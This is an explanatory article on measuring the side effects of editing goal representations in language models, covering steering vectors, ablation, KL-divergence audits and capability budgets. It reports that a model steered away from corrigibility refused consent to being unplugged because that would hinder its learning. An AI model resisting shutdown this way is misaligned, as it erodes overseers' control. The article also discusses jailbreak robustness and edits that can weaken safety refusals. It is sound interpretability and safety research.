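# Measuring the side effects of editing goal representations in language models

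## What does it mean to edit a goal inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further, which alters its weights (the numbers it learned in training), or by putting instructions in its prompt. Researchers also look inside the model for the activity that accompanies a behaviour and change that activity directly. When the behaviour seems to express a goal, such as avoiding shutdown or pleasing the user, this is an attempt to edit the goal itself.

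Editing a model's goals is appealing because the change might be narrow. A developer whose model argues against being switched off would like to remove that tendency without affecting the model's arithmetic or its refusal to help with crimes. Only measurement can show whether an edit does this, and describing the measurements requires a few defined terms. A *drive* is a lasting tendency towards some outcome. A *goal representation* is whatever activations or weights encode what the model pursues. An *edit* is any change to activations or weights meant to alter one drive. *Collateral damage* is any unintended change that comes with an edit, whether in ability, coherence or other behaviour.

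### Activations and directions

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model combines information from each token and the ones before it, then adds the result to that token's list, making the list a running total (the "residual stream"). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

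An *activation* is the list of numbers a model computes at a given layer for a given token. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small Meta model used in much of this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation (Raj, 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*). The model uses the same weights for every text but computes new activations each time.

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Most edits are based on the idea that a concept can correspond to a direction in that space, so that the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The dot product $h \cdot u$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along a direction $u$ of length 1. It is the sum of the products of the corresponding numbers in the two lists. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) lists truthfulness, refusal and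 sentiment among the concepts for which researchers have reported such directions.

This is an approximation, and it is a poor one for some behaviours. Braun studied 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, and found that edits worked more reliably when examples of a behaviour and of its opposite were well separated along the direction. He concluded that edits become unreliable when a single straight direction is a poor fit for the model's representation of the behaviour.

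### A direction for survival instinct

A common recipe for finding a direction is contrastive activation addition, or CAA, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It needs questions with two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows its opposite. For survival instinct the questions concern matters such as whether the model consents to being unplugged. The researchers present each question twice, once with the letter of the first answer appended and once with the letter of the second, and record the activation at that letter. Everything before the letter is identical in the two versions, so subtracting one activation from the other cancels what they share. The researchers then average the differences over the whole set, which for survival instinct held 903 pairs:

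$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are the activations at one chosen layer for the two versions of question $i$, and $v$ is the resulting direction.

*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) explains that the activation at the last token contains information from all the text before it. The activation at "B" therefore reflects what option B means in that particular question, as well as the letter itself. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations always separate by letter, whatever the topic, and this part averages out only if the answer showing the behaviour is sometimes A and sometimes B. They also looked for a further separation by behaviour, which appeared about a third of the way through the layers. When they let the model continue writing after a supplied answer, it typically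 justified that answer, even when it would not normally have given it. This is modest evidence that the direction captures a stance as well as a letter.

The sign of the vector is a convention that differs between papers. Panickssery and colleagues label the survival-instinct answer that accepts shutdown as "positive", so adding their vector makes a model more willing to be shut down. Raj, who studied the same seven behaviours, labels the answer favouring continued operation as positive. Their survival-instinct results can be compared only after reversing the sign of one set.

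### Steering and ablation

*Steering* means adding the direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Positive values push the model towards the behaviour and negative values push it away. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt, testing one layer at a time. The effect peaked around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model. With $\alpha = 1$ at that layer, the average probability of the shutdown-accepting answer rose from 0.34 to 0.62 on 50 questions that were not used to build the vector. With $\alpha = -1$ it fell to 0.27, a much smaller change.

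The shift was smaller in free-text answers. GPT-4 rated the answers for acceptance of shutdown on a ten-point scale, and the average rose from 4.75 without steering to 5.66 with it. Individual replies could still differ sharply at double strength. When asked to consent to being unplugged, the model with the vector added wrote that it would not resist. With the vector subtracted, it wrote that it could not consent because unplugging would hinder its ability to learn and improve.

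The strength of an edit depends on the coefficient $\alpha$, the length of the vector $v$, and the length of the activations it is added to. Raj therefore divides the length of the added vector, $\alpha v$, by the typical length of the activations at that layer. If $v$ has length 10, $\alpha$ is 2 and the activations typically have length 100, the relative strength is 0.2. Typical activation length varies between layers and between models, so the same coefficient can produce a much stronger edit in one layer or model than in another.

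*Directional ablation* removes from the activations whatever lies along a direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

where $u$ is the direction rescaled to length 1. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with $h = (3, 4)$ and $u = (1, 0)$. Ablation gives $(0, 4)$. Steering by 2 along $u$ gives $(5, 4)$, and would have added the same 2 if the activation had started at $(0, 4)$ or $(30, 4)$. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) counts this as a major limitation of steering by addition: the method takes no account of how much of the behaviour is already present. Ablation does take account of it, since an activation with nothing along $u$ passes through unchanged. It has a difficulty of its own, though, which is that zero need not be the neutral value. If activations on ordinary text usually extend some way along $u$, setting them all to zero disturbs ordinary text too.

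In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), the researchers apply ablation at every layer and every token position. They also give an equivalent form that changes the weights. For every weight matrix $W$ whose output goes into the residual stream, they compute

$$W' = W - u\,u^{\top} W$$

after which no layer can write anything along $u$, and there is nothing left to remove. The outputs come out the same either way. The practical difference is that an operator can switch off a runtime edit, while the altered weights stay altered for everyone who uses that copy of the model.

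Two other kinds of edit recur in the literature. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They can then clamp one feature, holding it at a chosen value while the model runs. They can also edit weights in ways other than ablation, for instance to replace one stored fact with another, and the change applies in every later run.

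### What counts as a goal

These operations require only a direction, which can represent sentiment or politeness as easily as a wish to survive, so the model need not have a goal. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, shows most clearly what editing a goal in the full sense would take. His plan, which he calls "Just Retarget the Search", has three steps: find the AI's internal concept for whatever the developers want it to aim at, such as the user's intention; find the internal process by which the AI searches for ways to reach its aims; and rewire that process to aim at the concept.

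Wentworth says the plan assumes that the AI has formed a usable internal concept of the target, and that training has produced a general-purpose search process that can be pointed at different targets. If both hold, the plan removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained system's goal differs from the one its developers trained it for. Wentworth did not think the plan was robust enough to try on a superintelligence. Developers would still have to choose the right target, and a slightly wrong one could be fatal. He also expected that they would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a badly aimed search could take hold.

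If Wentworth's picture is right, editing a goal should do little harm to a model's abilities, because the edit changes only the target of the machinery for getting things done. The second assumption is therefore the one that matters for side effects, and it drew the most resistance in the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. The first commenter doubted that the systems people care about will work by retargetable search, because search takes more computation than rules of thumb. A model that weighs ten plans and picks the best owes most of its competence to whatever produced those ten. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. One could set its search to maximise the number of pawns on the board, but its rules for judging positions are about winning, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless for the new goal.

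The reply to the first commenter was that a system can generate rules of thumb for a new goal when it needs them. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance, ignoring the walls, is a useful guide to any destination. Many such rules depend on the environment and hardly on the goal. The first commenter eventually agreed that a program built this way was plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting should fail on it. They still expected real systems to be more closely tuned to the domains they were trained on.

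That disagreement still suggests what an experimenter should expect. If a model's competence is mostly general, an edit can change its goal without side effects. If its competence consists largely of habits that developed around a particular goal, changing the goal in one place will either leave those habits running, so the edit has a weak effect, or break them, which causes collateral damage.

Most experiments on language models do much less than retarget a search. Experimenters choose a behaviour that a goal would explain, typically sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy), corrigibility (accepting correction), survival instinct or myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later). They compute a direction from contrasting answers, edit along it, and infer from the changed answers that a drive has changed. This inference is weaker than the names of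 the datasets suggest. In the unplugging example from Panickssery and colleagues, the steered reply opens by denying that the model has feelings or can consent in the classical sense. The edit may have weakened a drive to keep running, but it could equally have changed how the model describes itself or made it more willing to agree to requests in general. A question with two answers cannot distinguish between these explanations.

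The labels also overlap in meaning. In Raj's definitions, the corrigible answer accepts correction, modification or shutdown, and the answer opposed to survival instinct accepts termination or replacement. An edit that lowers survival instinct and raises corrigibility may therefore have made a single change that both datasets measure. Researchers have to decide which behaviors belong to the drive they meant to edit before they can count such a change as a side effect.

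### Why edits spill over

Editing a model's activations along one direction can also change them along another, partly because of geometry. Let $u$ and $w$ be directions of length 1, where $u$ is associated with the target behaviour and $w$ with some other behaviour. Their cosine, which equals $u \cdot w$ because both have length 1, measures how closely they align. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If it is 0.3, steering 5 units along $u$ also adds $5 \times 0.3 = 1.5$ units along $w$.

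If an activation has length 1 and lies wholly along $w$, its component along $u$ is 0.3. Ablating $u$ subtracts $0.3u$, which reduces the component along $w$ to $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$, so the other behaviour loses 9% of its signal. This is a smaller change than steering made, but the size of the change depends on the activation. In general, ablating $u$ changes the component along $w$ by 0.3 times the activation's component along $u$. If the component along $u$ is 5, ablation reduces the component along $w$ by 1.5, the same amount that steering added.

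A cosine of 0.3 would be very large for directions picked at random. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so steering 5 units along one would move the activations less than 0.1 units along the other. Directions that researchers extract from a model can overlap more, because the two behaviours may be related in meaning or because datasets that share a question format may add a common component to both directions.

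The geometry describes the activation at the moment of the edit, but not how later layers process it. Those layers are nonlinear, so a small change may fade away or may push a computation over a threshold. Two directions at right angles in one layer may also feed into the same computation a few layers later. Raj found that the cosine between two directions only weakly predicts how far steering along one shifts the behaviour associated with the other, so measuring side effects requires running the edited model.

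### Efficacy and specificity

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) defines two terms that are useful for those measurements. *Efficacy* is how far an edit changes the property it targets. *Specificity* is how far it leaves everything else unchanged, and the paper divides this into three kinds.

The main example is overrefusal, the tendency of safety-trained models to turn down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. An edit against overrefusal has efficacy if the model now helps with the prop knife. It has *general specificity* if the model still writes fluently and performs as well as before on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics. It has *control specificity* if closely related behaviour that should not change stays the same, which here means that the model still refuses requests that really are harmful.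 It has *robust specificity* if the model also keeps refusing them when inputs are shifted or hostile, for example when a user puts the harmful request in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.

For each kind they take a score $m$ on which higher is better and report the difference

$$\Delta = m(\mathcal{M}') - m(\mathcal{M})$$

between the edited model $\mathcal{M}'$ and the original $\mathcal{M}$, so a large negative value means damage. It is easy to confuse robust specificity with a more familiar test, whether the edit still works on new kinds of input. That test concerns efficacy. An edit against overrefusal could pass it, by making the model helpful on harmless requests of every sort, and still leave the model easier to jailbreak.

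The same scheme applies to an edit against shutdown avoidance. Efficacy would mean that the model accepts being switched off more readily. General specificity would cover its mathematics and prose. For control specificity, reasonable neighbouring behaviours to test include refusing harmful instructions and objecting when a user is about to delete their own work by mistake. Both might suffer if the edit had made the model more compliant in general. Robust specificity would repeat those checks with a user who is trying to exploit that compliance. Choosing the neighbours is a matter of judgement, and an experimenter who picks only distant ones will overstate the edit's specificity.

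Researchers have applied these tests unevenly. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier methods and benchmarks and found that eight included a check of general specificity, usually a measure of fluency or a standard ability test. Two included a check of control specificity, one of them only partial. None included a test of robust specificity, where Goyal and Daumé found most of the damage in their own experiments.

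## How much did the model change on unrelated inputs?

A score on a chosen task can only reveal damage to that task. A cruder check, which needs no task, is to give the original and edited models the same text, unrelated to the edit, and compare the probabilities they compute for the next token. A difference shows that the edit changed the model's predictions on that text, but not whether the change matters.

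The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Let $P(w)$ be the original model's probability for token $w$ and $Q(w)$ the edited model's. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\ln\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

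Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and an edit changed their probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). The three terms of the divergence are $0.7\ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.1079$, $0.2\ln(0.2/0.25) = -0.0446$ and $0.1\ln(0.1/0.15) = -0.0405$, which add up to about 0.023 nats. The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, so exponentiating it gives the geometric mean of that ratio, $e^{0.023} \approx 1.023$. On average, the original model gives the tokens it samples a probability about 2.3% higher than the edited model does.

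### Why the order matters

Putting the edited model first in the formula gives 0.024 nats for the same example, so the order hardly matters here, but it matters a lot when one model assigns almost no probability to a token that the other often produces. If the original model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the edited model gives them 0.999 and 0.001, the divergence is 2.76 nats with the original first and 0.69 nats with the edited model first.

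The order of the models matters because KL divergence weights each token's log ratio by the token's probability under the first model. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that, with the original model first, the divergence becomes very large when the edited model gives little probability to a token that was likely before. With the edited model first, it becomes very large when the edited model gives high probability to a token that was unlikely before.

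Most audits put the original model first in the KL divergence, which is better for detecting lost behaviour than new behaviour. Suppose the original model begins its answer to a harmful request with a refusal with probability 0.999 and with "Sure" with probability 0.001, while the edited model splits evenly between them. With the original first, this alarming change gives a divergence of only 0.69 nats, and the figure could not have exceeded $\ln 2$, or 0.693, however rare "Sure" had been before. With the edited model first, the divergence is 2.76 nats, and it grows without limit as the original probability of "Sure" approaches zero. Audits concerned with behaviour that an edit might add should report both orders.

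### Taking the measurement

The experimenter first collects neutral prompts that are separate from the data used to build or test the edit. If the two overlap, some of the intended change will count as damage. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) sets out a protocol for auditing steering experiments, and one of its studies used 256 unrelated prompts.

The next choice is the token horizon, the number of positions at which to compare the models. Luo and colleagues fix it at 16 tokens. Both models must process the same text. If each wrote its own continuation, every comparison after the first differing word would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of a different context. A sensible choice is to let the original model write the continuation and have the edited model compute probabilities for it. Summing the divergences across positions and averaging over many continuations then estimates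 the divergence between the two models' distributions over whole continuations.

The experimenter then averages over the prompts, and should state whether the figure for each prompt is a sum over tokens or a mean per token. With a 16-token horizon, the two differ by a factor of 16. The logarithm becomes numerically unstable when a probability is close to zero, so Park and colleagues add a small offset to the probabilities.

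The mean divergence is not enough by itself, because it can hide large changes on a few prompts. If 990 prompts have a divergence of 0.001 and 10 have a divergence of 5, the mean is only 0.051. That is below the cut-off of 0.1 used in the SteeringSafety benchmark, even though the edit has transformed the output on 1% of prompts. The median, 0.001, is even less informative. The mean of the worst 1% is 5, which makes the problem visible, and the experimenter can then read those ten prompts to find out what they have in common.

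Researchers can also use the measurement to set the strength of an edit. Luo and colleagues adjust the steering coefficient until the divergence on the neutral bank falls between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the target behaviour. They can then compare a steering vector with control directions at about the same divergence. They stress that the match holds only for the chosen prompts, horizon and model setting. An edit that produces a divergence of 0.1 on one bank may therefore produce a different divergence on another.

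### Small edits and the Fisher information

For small edits there is a formula that predicts the divergence. If the edit adds $c\,v$ to the activations, where $v$ is the steering vector and $c$ its coefficient, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^{2}\,v^{\top} F\, v$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sensitive the output distribution is to movement in each direction. The square appears because the divergence is zero at $c = 0$ and never negative, so it has a minimum there and rises with the square of the distance nearby. Doubling a small edit therefore roughly quadruples its divergence.

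$F$ is easiest to understand at the end of the network, where the model computes a score for every token and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so the divergence depends only on how the score changes differ between tokens. To a good approximation, it is half the variance of the score changes, with each token weighted by its original probability. In the three-token example, the scores changed by −0.154, 0.223 and 0.405. Half their weighted variance is 0.021, and the true divergence is 0.023.

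Edits usually act many layers before the final one. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) carries the output sensitivity back to the edited layer with the formula $F = J^{\top} H J$. Here $H$ is the Fisher information at the final layer, and $J$ describes how a small change at the edited layer changes the final activation.

Two vectors of equal length can therefore change the output by very different amounts. For example, if the activations have only two numbers and $F$ has 4 and 0.01 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, a step of length 0.2 along the first axis gives $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.04 \times 4 = 0.08$ nats. A step of the same length along the second axis gives 0.0002 nats, 400 times less. Raj's measure of relative strength has the same problem because it also depends only on length.

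In real models, sensitivity varies across directions at least as much as in the invented example. In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 numbers, Wang and colleagues computed $F$ exactly and found that the most sensitive direction was tens of millions of times as sensitive as the least. They estimated that about 18 directions account for most of the sensitivity at layer 3, and about 131 at layer 11. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the estimate was between three and six, although they could examine only the 50 leading directions in these models. A random vector in such a space points mostly along directions that barely affect the next token, so it can be long and still look harmless.

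$F$ also varies with the text. Suppose only two tokens are possible and an edit raises the score of one by 1. If each token started with probability 0.5, the formula gives 0.125 nats. If the raised token started at 0.01, it gives about 0.005. A bank full of highly predictable text, such as famous quotations or boilerplate, will therefore tend to make any edit look mild.

It is less clear how far the approximation can be trusted. Luo and colleagues fitted the relation between coefficient and divergence 12 times, and the quadratic law held each time. Wang and colleagues derived a radius within which the formula is guaranteed to be accurate, but in a small artificial model their steps exceeded it by a median factor of between 82 and 1,183, depending on the model's size. The direction given by the formula was still almost exactly right at those distances, with a cosine of at least 0.997 to the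 true optimum, but no similar evidence supports its value for the divergence. The formula is useful for finding the vector that will disturb the output least, but an audit should compute the actual divergence by running both models.

### Where the measure came from

Researchers who edited facts in language models faced the problem of measuring changes on unrelated inputs before those who edited goals did. Two papers from that period explain why a full comparison of probabilities replaced simpler tests. Both are now mainly of historical interest because they used GPT-2 and GPT-J, which have at most 6 billion parameters.

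*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which changes the weights of one layer so that the model associates a subject with a new property, for instance the Space Needle with Paris. While computing the edit, ROME applies a KL penalty, with the edited model as the first argument, on prompts of the form "Space Needle is a". The penalty is meant to keep the model from treating the subject as a different kind of thing. One evaluation checked specificity by asking the edited model unrelated questions. GPT-2 XL answered only 24.2% of these correctly before any edit, so there were few correct answers for an edit to damage.

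The CounterFact dataset includes a harder check, the neighbourhood test. For example, after an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model is prompted for Montesquieu's native language, which should still be French. The model passes if it gives "French" a higher probability than "English". ROME looked very precise by this standard.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, showed that the standard was too easy to meet. When they edited a small GPT-2 model to place the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make it complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The neighbourhood test did not detect this because its prompts never mention the edited subject. It also measures only two tokens, so it could not show that the Louvre edit had raised the scores of related words such as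 "Vatican".

Putting the edited statement in front of every neighbourhood prompt reduced the share that ROME passed on GPT-J from 79% to 33%. Part of that drop comes from the prompts themselves, because the unedited model also fell, from 83% to 63%. A second measure, the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary with the original model first, is less affected by this problem because it compares the two models on identical prompts. With the added statement, ROME's divergence rose about fivefold on GPT-J and more than twentyfold on GPT-2 XL.

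The new prompts also changed which method looked best. On GPT-J, MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the edit over several layers, caused less than a third as much divergence as constrained fine-tuning on the old prompts, but nearly twice as much on the new ones. But fine-tuning's edits carried over less well to rephrased questions. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues tested only single edits, and they found the weakness by inspecting cases by hand, so they may have missed other failures.

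Tests of edits to drives have the same problem, though it affects some kinds of edit more than others. Testing on recipes and weather reports will detect the effects of steering, which acts on every text. But it can miss the effects of directional ablation and many weight edits, because a recipe may never produce the activation they depend on. For an edit against shutdown avoidance, an equivalent of the revised test would run the recipe prompts twice, once unchanged and once after a sentence about a computer being switched off.

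### What a small divergence can hide

Small changes add up over a long answer. A steady 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens. Since $e^5$ is about 148, a typical 500-token answer from the original model is then roughly 150 times less probable under the edited one. The same total could come from a slight shift in vocabulary throughout the answer or from a tendency towards a different conclusion, and measuring over a short horizon, such as 16 tokens, will not distinguish the two.

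Averaging can also hide a large change at a single token. If an edit causes a divergence of 5 nats at one token in a 100-token answer and none elsewhere, the mean is 0.05 nats per token. But if that token is the "not" in "I will not delete the files", the change can reverse the meaning of the answer.

The deeper limitation is that KL divergence does not depend on what the tokens mean. Suppose the original model begins a reply with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Certainly" 40% of the time, and an edit changes these to 95% and 5%. The divergence is 0.56 nats, but no user would care. Now suppose the model is asked whether to delete a folder. The original answers "no" 55% of the time and "yes" 45% of the time, and the edit swaps the two figures. The divergence is only 0.02 nats, nearly thirty times smaller. But many systems always output the most probable token, and in those the edit changes the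 answer from "no" to "yes" and the folder is deleted.

Park and colleagues noticed that a low divergence can conceal a reordering of the likely tokens, and they report a second measure to catch it:

$$\sum_{z} P(z)\,\left|\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}'(z)} - \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}(z)}\right|$$

where $\mathrm{rank}(z)$ is a token's place in the original's order of probability and $\mathrm{rank}'(z)$ its place after the edit. Applied to these examples, it gives 0 for "Sure" and "Certainly", whose order did not change, and 0.5 for the folder. It is a cheap addition to an audit and covers this particular gap. It has no more access to meaning than the divergence does, though, and would also give about 0.5 if "Sure" and "Certainly" had started at 51% and 49% and traded places.

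### Steering with less disturbance

The Fisher information can help design an edit as well as predict its side effects. In the two-number example, $F$ has 4 and 0.01 on its diagonal. If a concept's strength is the sum of the two numbers, an edit can raise it by 1 by adding 0.5 to each, with a predicted output change of 0.50 nats. Adding 0.0025 to the first and 0.9975 to the second strengthens the concept equally, but the predicted output change is only 0.005 nats. The second edit is a longer vector, but it mostly changes the number that has little effect on the output. Two methods published in 2026 apply this idea to real models.

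Park and colleagues call theirs dual steering, and it acts on the final activation, just before softmax. Their illustration is the prompt "He is my", with the aim of changing male to female. Ideally "father" would lose probability to "mother", and "friend" would stay where it was. They assume a linear probe, which is a direction along which one can read off how strongly the activation expresses the concept. Standard steering adds the probe direction to the activation. Dual steering takes many small steps $\Delta\lambda$, each of which solves

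$$H\,\Delta\lambda = \varepsilon\,\beta$$

where $\beta$ is the probe direction, $\varepsilon$ a small number and $H$ the Fisher information at the current point. They prove that the resulting path leads to the smallest divergence from the original for a given reading on the probe. If the concept can be separated cleanly from everything else in the prediction, it also minimises the change in everything else.

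They tested this on Gemma-3-4B with changes of verb form and a switch from English to French, and on an image-text model with changes such as dog to cat. In their plots, dual steering preserved the rest of the distribution better than standard steering, but they give no summary number. However, the probes did not satisfy the assumption behind the proof, because activations with the same probe reading could differ in how strongly they expressed the concept. Standard steering also kept the divergence low for several concepts when the direction was a plain difference between average activations, which is close to how researchers build most vectors for drives, though it could still change the order of the other tokens.

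Wang and colleagues' method, FishBack, applies more widely because most steering takes place in earlier layers. It uses the matrix $F = J^{\top} H J$ for the layer being edited to solve for the vector that produces a required change in the concept with the lowest predicted divergence. They compared FishBack with five existing methods on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". Every method had to reach the same probability of the new form, so that none could seem to have smaller side effects just because it changed the verb form less.

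On GPT-2 Small, the existing methods caused a median of 1.4 to 6.5 times as much off-target divergence as FishBack, depending on the method. Contrastive activation addition, the method behind the survival-instinct vector, had the lowest median ratio and caused less divergence than FishBack in nearly a third of the comparisons. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, the median ratios ranged from 1.8 to 3.6. Replacing only $F$ with a matrix that treats all directions alike raised the divergence by median factors of 1.3, 1.8 and 2.5 on the three models, which is good evidence that the geometry is responsible for the gain.

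The gain nearly vanished about three-quarters of the way through the two larger models, where only 3 of 36 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The comparisons include only cases in which both methods reached the required probability. On Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached it 68% to 75% of the time, more often than any rival. On the larger models, FishBack also needs the equivalent of about 340 partial runs of the network for each context, whereas ordinary steering reuses one stored vector.

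The quantity FishBack reduces is also narrower than "off-target divergence" suggests. Wang and colleagues remove all the verbs in their word pairs from the vocabulary, rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the divergence on those. They selected contexts in which the three most probable tokens were all such verbs, with a combined probability of at least 0.7, so their figures describe changes to at most 30% of the original prediction. An edit that replaced "runs" with "eats" would not show up in these figures. Park and colleagues avoid this by merging each pair into a single entry and keeping it in the sum, so a shift from one verb to another still counts.

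Both calculations depend on a list of the words that express the concept. Such a list is easy to write for verb endings but close to impossible for shutdown avoidance, which a model can express in almost any words. Both also measure side effects only in the contexts where the experimenter wanted a change. A developer who used either method to weaken a drive would still have to run the original and edited models on a bank of neutral inputs to find out what changed in other contexts.

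## Did the model lose abilities?

The same divergence on neutral prompts can accompany different losses of ability. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed configurations with their originals, and reports that the same divergence changes the most probable token less often on school mathematics than on ordinary text. To find out whether an edited model has lost an ability, an experimenter has to give it and the original the same test of that ability.

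### What the usual tests measure

The most common test is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to law. ARC-Challenge consists of multiple-choice science questions. HellaSwag tests common sense. The model is given the start of a scene and has to pick the plausible ending from several options. GSM8K consists of school-level math word problems. The model writes out its working, but the score usually depends only on the final number.

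Perplexity needs no questions. The experimenter runs the model over existing text, such as the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-2, and records the probability $Q(w_t)$ it gives to each token that actually comes next:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln Q(w_t)\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 10 tokens. Perplexity is sensitive to small disturbances because every token contributes to it, but a rise does not show which ability got worse.

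Multiple-choice scores can miss large changes in a model's probabilities. An answer counts as correct whenever the right option has the highest probability, so an edit could cut that probability from 0.9 to 0.4 without changing the score if the three wrong options had 0.2 each. Long solutions are more sensitive because they depend on many choices in a row. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and an edit lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 97%. If any mistake makes the final answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer falls from 82% to 54%, compared with a drop of only two percentage points on a one-step question. Models can correct some of their own mistakes, so the real loss is smaller unless the edit has also weakened that ability.

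A multiple-choice test may also give the edit very few tokens to act on. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) applied a steering vector only at the last token position at each step of generation. The model answers an MMLU question in a single pass, so the vector acted only once, and accuracy stayed flat at every strength they tried. When they steered every position, accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.36. They switched to GSM8K as their main ability test because the model writes out its working, and the vector acts on every token of it.

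MMLU is sometimes more sensitive to damage than tests of open-ended answers, though. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty or compassion at all token positions, and MMLU scores suffered more than scores on two tests of open-ended answers. An audit needs both kinds of test, and the steering should be applied at the same positions that the edit will affect in use.

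### Choosing a strength under a capability budget

Most edits do more damage as they get stronger, so whether steering harms a model depends on how strongly it is applied. It is more useful to measure how much a developer can change behaviour while keeping the loss of ability acceptable. A *capability budget* is a limit, fixed in advance, on how far an edit may lower a model's scores on ability tests. Raj built a selection procedure around such a budget and applied it to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The seven target behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, myopic reward and coordination with other AI systems. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gives 56 cases.

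The procedure first splits the questions for each behaviour into three sets: one to build the vector, one to choose the settings and one held back for the final test. Survival instinct had 572, 191 and 190 questions in these sets, while corrigibility had only 204, 68 and 68.

Raj then chose the layer based only on behaviour, using two scans. Raj first tested every layer at strengths of −1 and +1 to find where behaviour differed most between the two. Raj then tested nine strengths between −2 and 2 at each of nine layers around that point, and chose the layer with the largest combined gain in the two directions. The chosen layers were between about a third and half of the way through the network in three of the models, and about two-thirds of the way through in Qwen2.5.

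The ability tests came in only once the layer was fixed. At each strength $\alpha$, Raj measured the change in accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, using about 1,500 questions from each, and took the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, $L_k(\alpha)$ for benchmark $k$. With $\Delta B(\alpha)$ for the change in the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, $d$ for the desired direction (+1 or −1) and $\varepsilon$ for the budget, the rule is

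$$\alpha^{*} = \arg\max_{\alpha}\; d\,\Delta B(\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{k} L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

where $\alpha$ is either zero or has the same sign as $d$. Suppose strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 raise the behaviour by 0.05, 0.11 and 0.16, and their worst lower bounds are −0.8, −2.4 and −3.6 points. A 3-point budget selects a strength of 1, and a 1-point budget selects 0.5. If no useful strength fits the budget, the rule returns zero and leaves the model unedited. Because the rule looks at the worst benchmark, a gain in science cannot pay for a loss in common sense.

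Raj selected settings using limits on ability loss of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, then froze those settings and tested them on new behavioural and ability questions. A setting passed if the lower bound of its interval for behavioural gain was above zero and its lower bound on every benchmark stayed within the loss limit. Raj did not retry settings that failed.

One weakness is that the best layer for changing a behaviour may not be the one with the fewest side effects. In the three models other than Qwen2.5, 15 of the 21 chosen layers were about 42% of the way through the network. In a separate experiment at a fixed relative strength, steering one behaviour also disturbed the others most at that depth, by about 0.036 on average, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths tested. Searching over layer and strength together might have found better trade-offs between changing the target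 behaviour and limiting side effects.

### What survived on new questions

Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, the mean behavioural gain was almost the same on new questions (0.124) as on the questions used for selection (0.125). Random vectors of the same length, vectors built from shuffled labels, and random vectors matched for their divergence on unrelated prompts all had almost no effect on the target.

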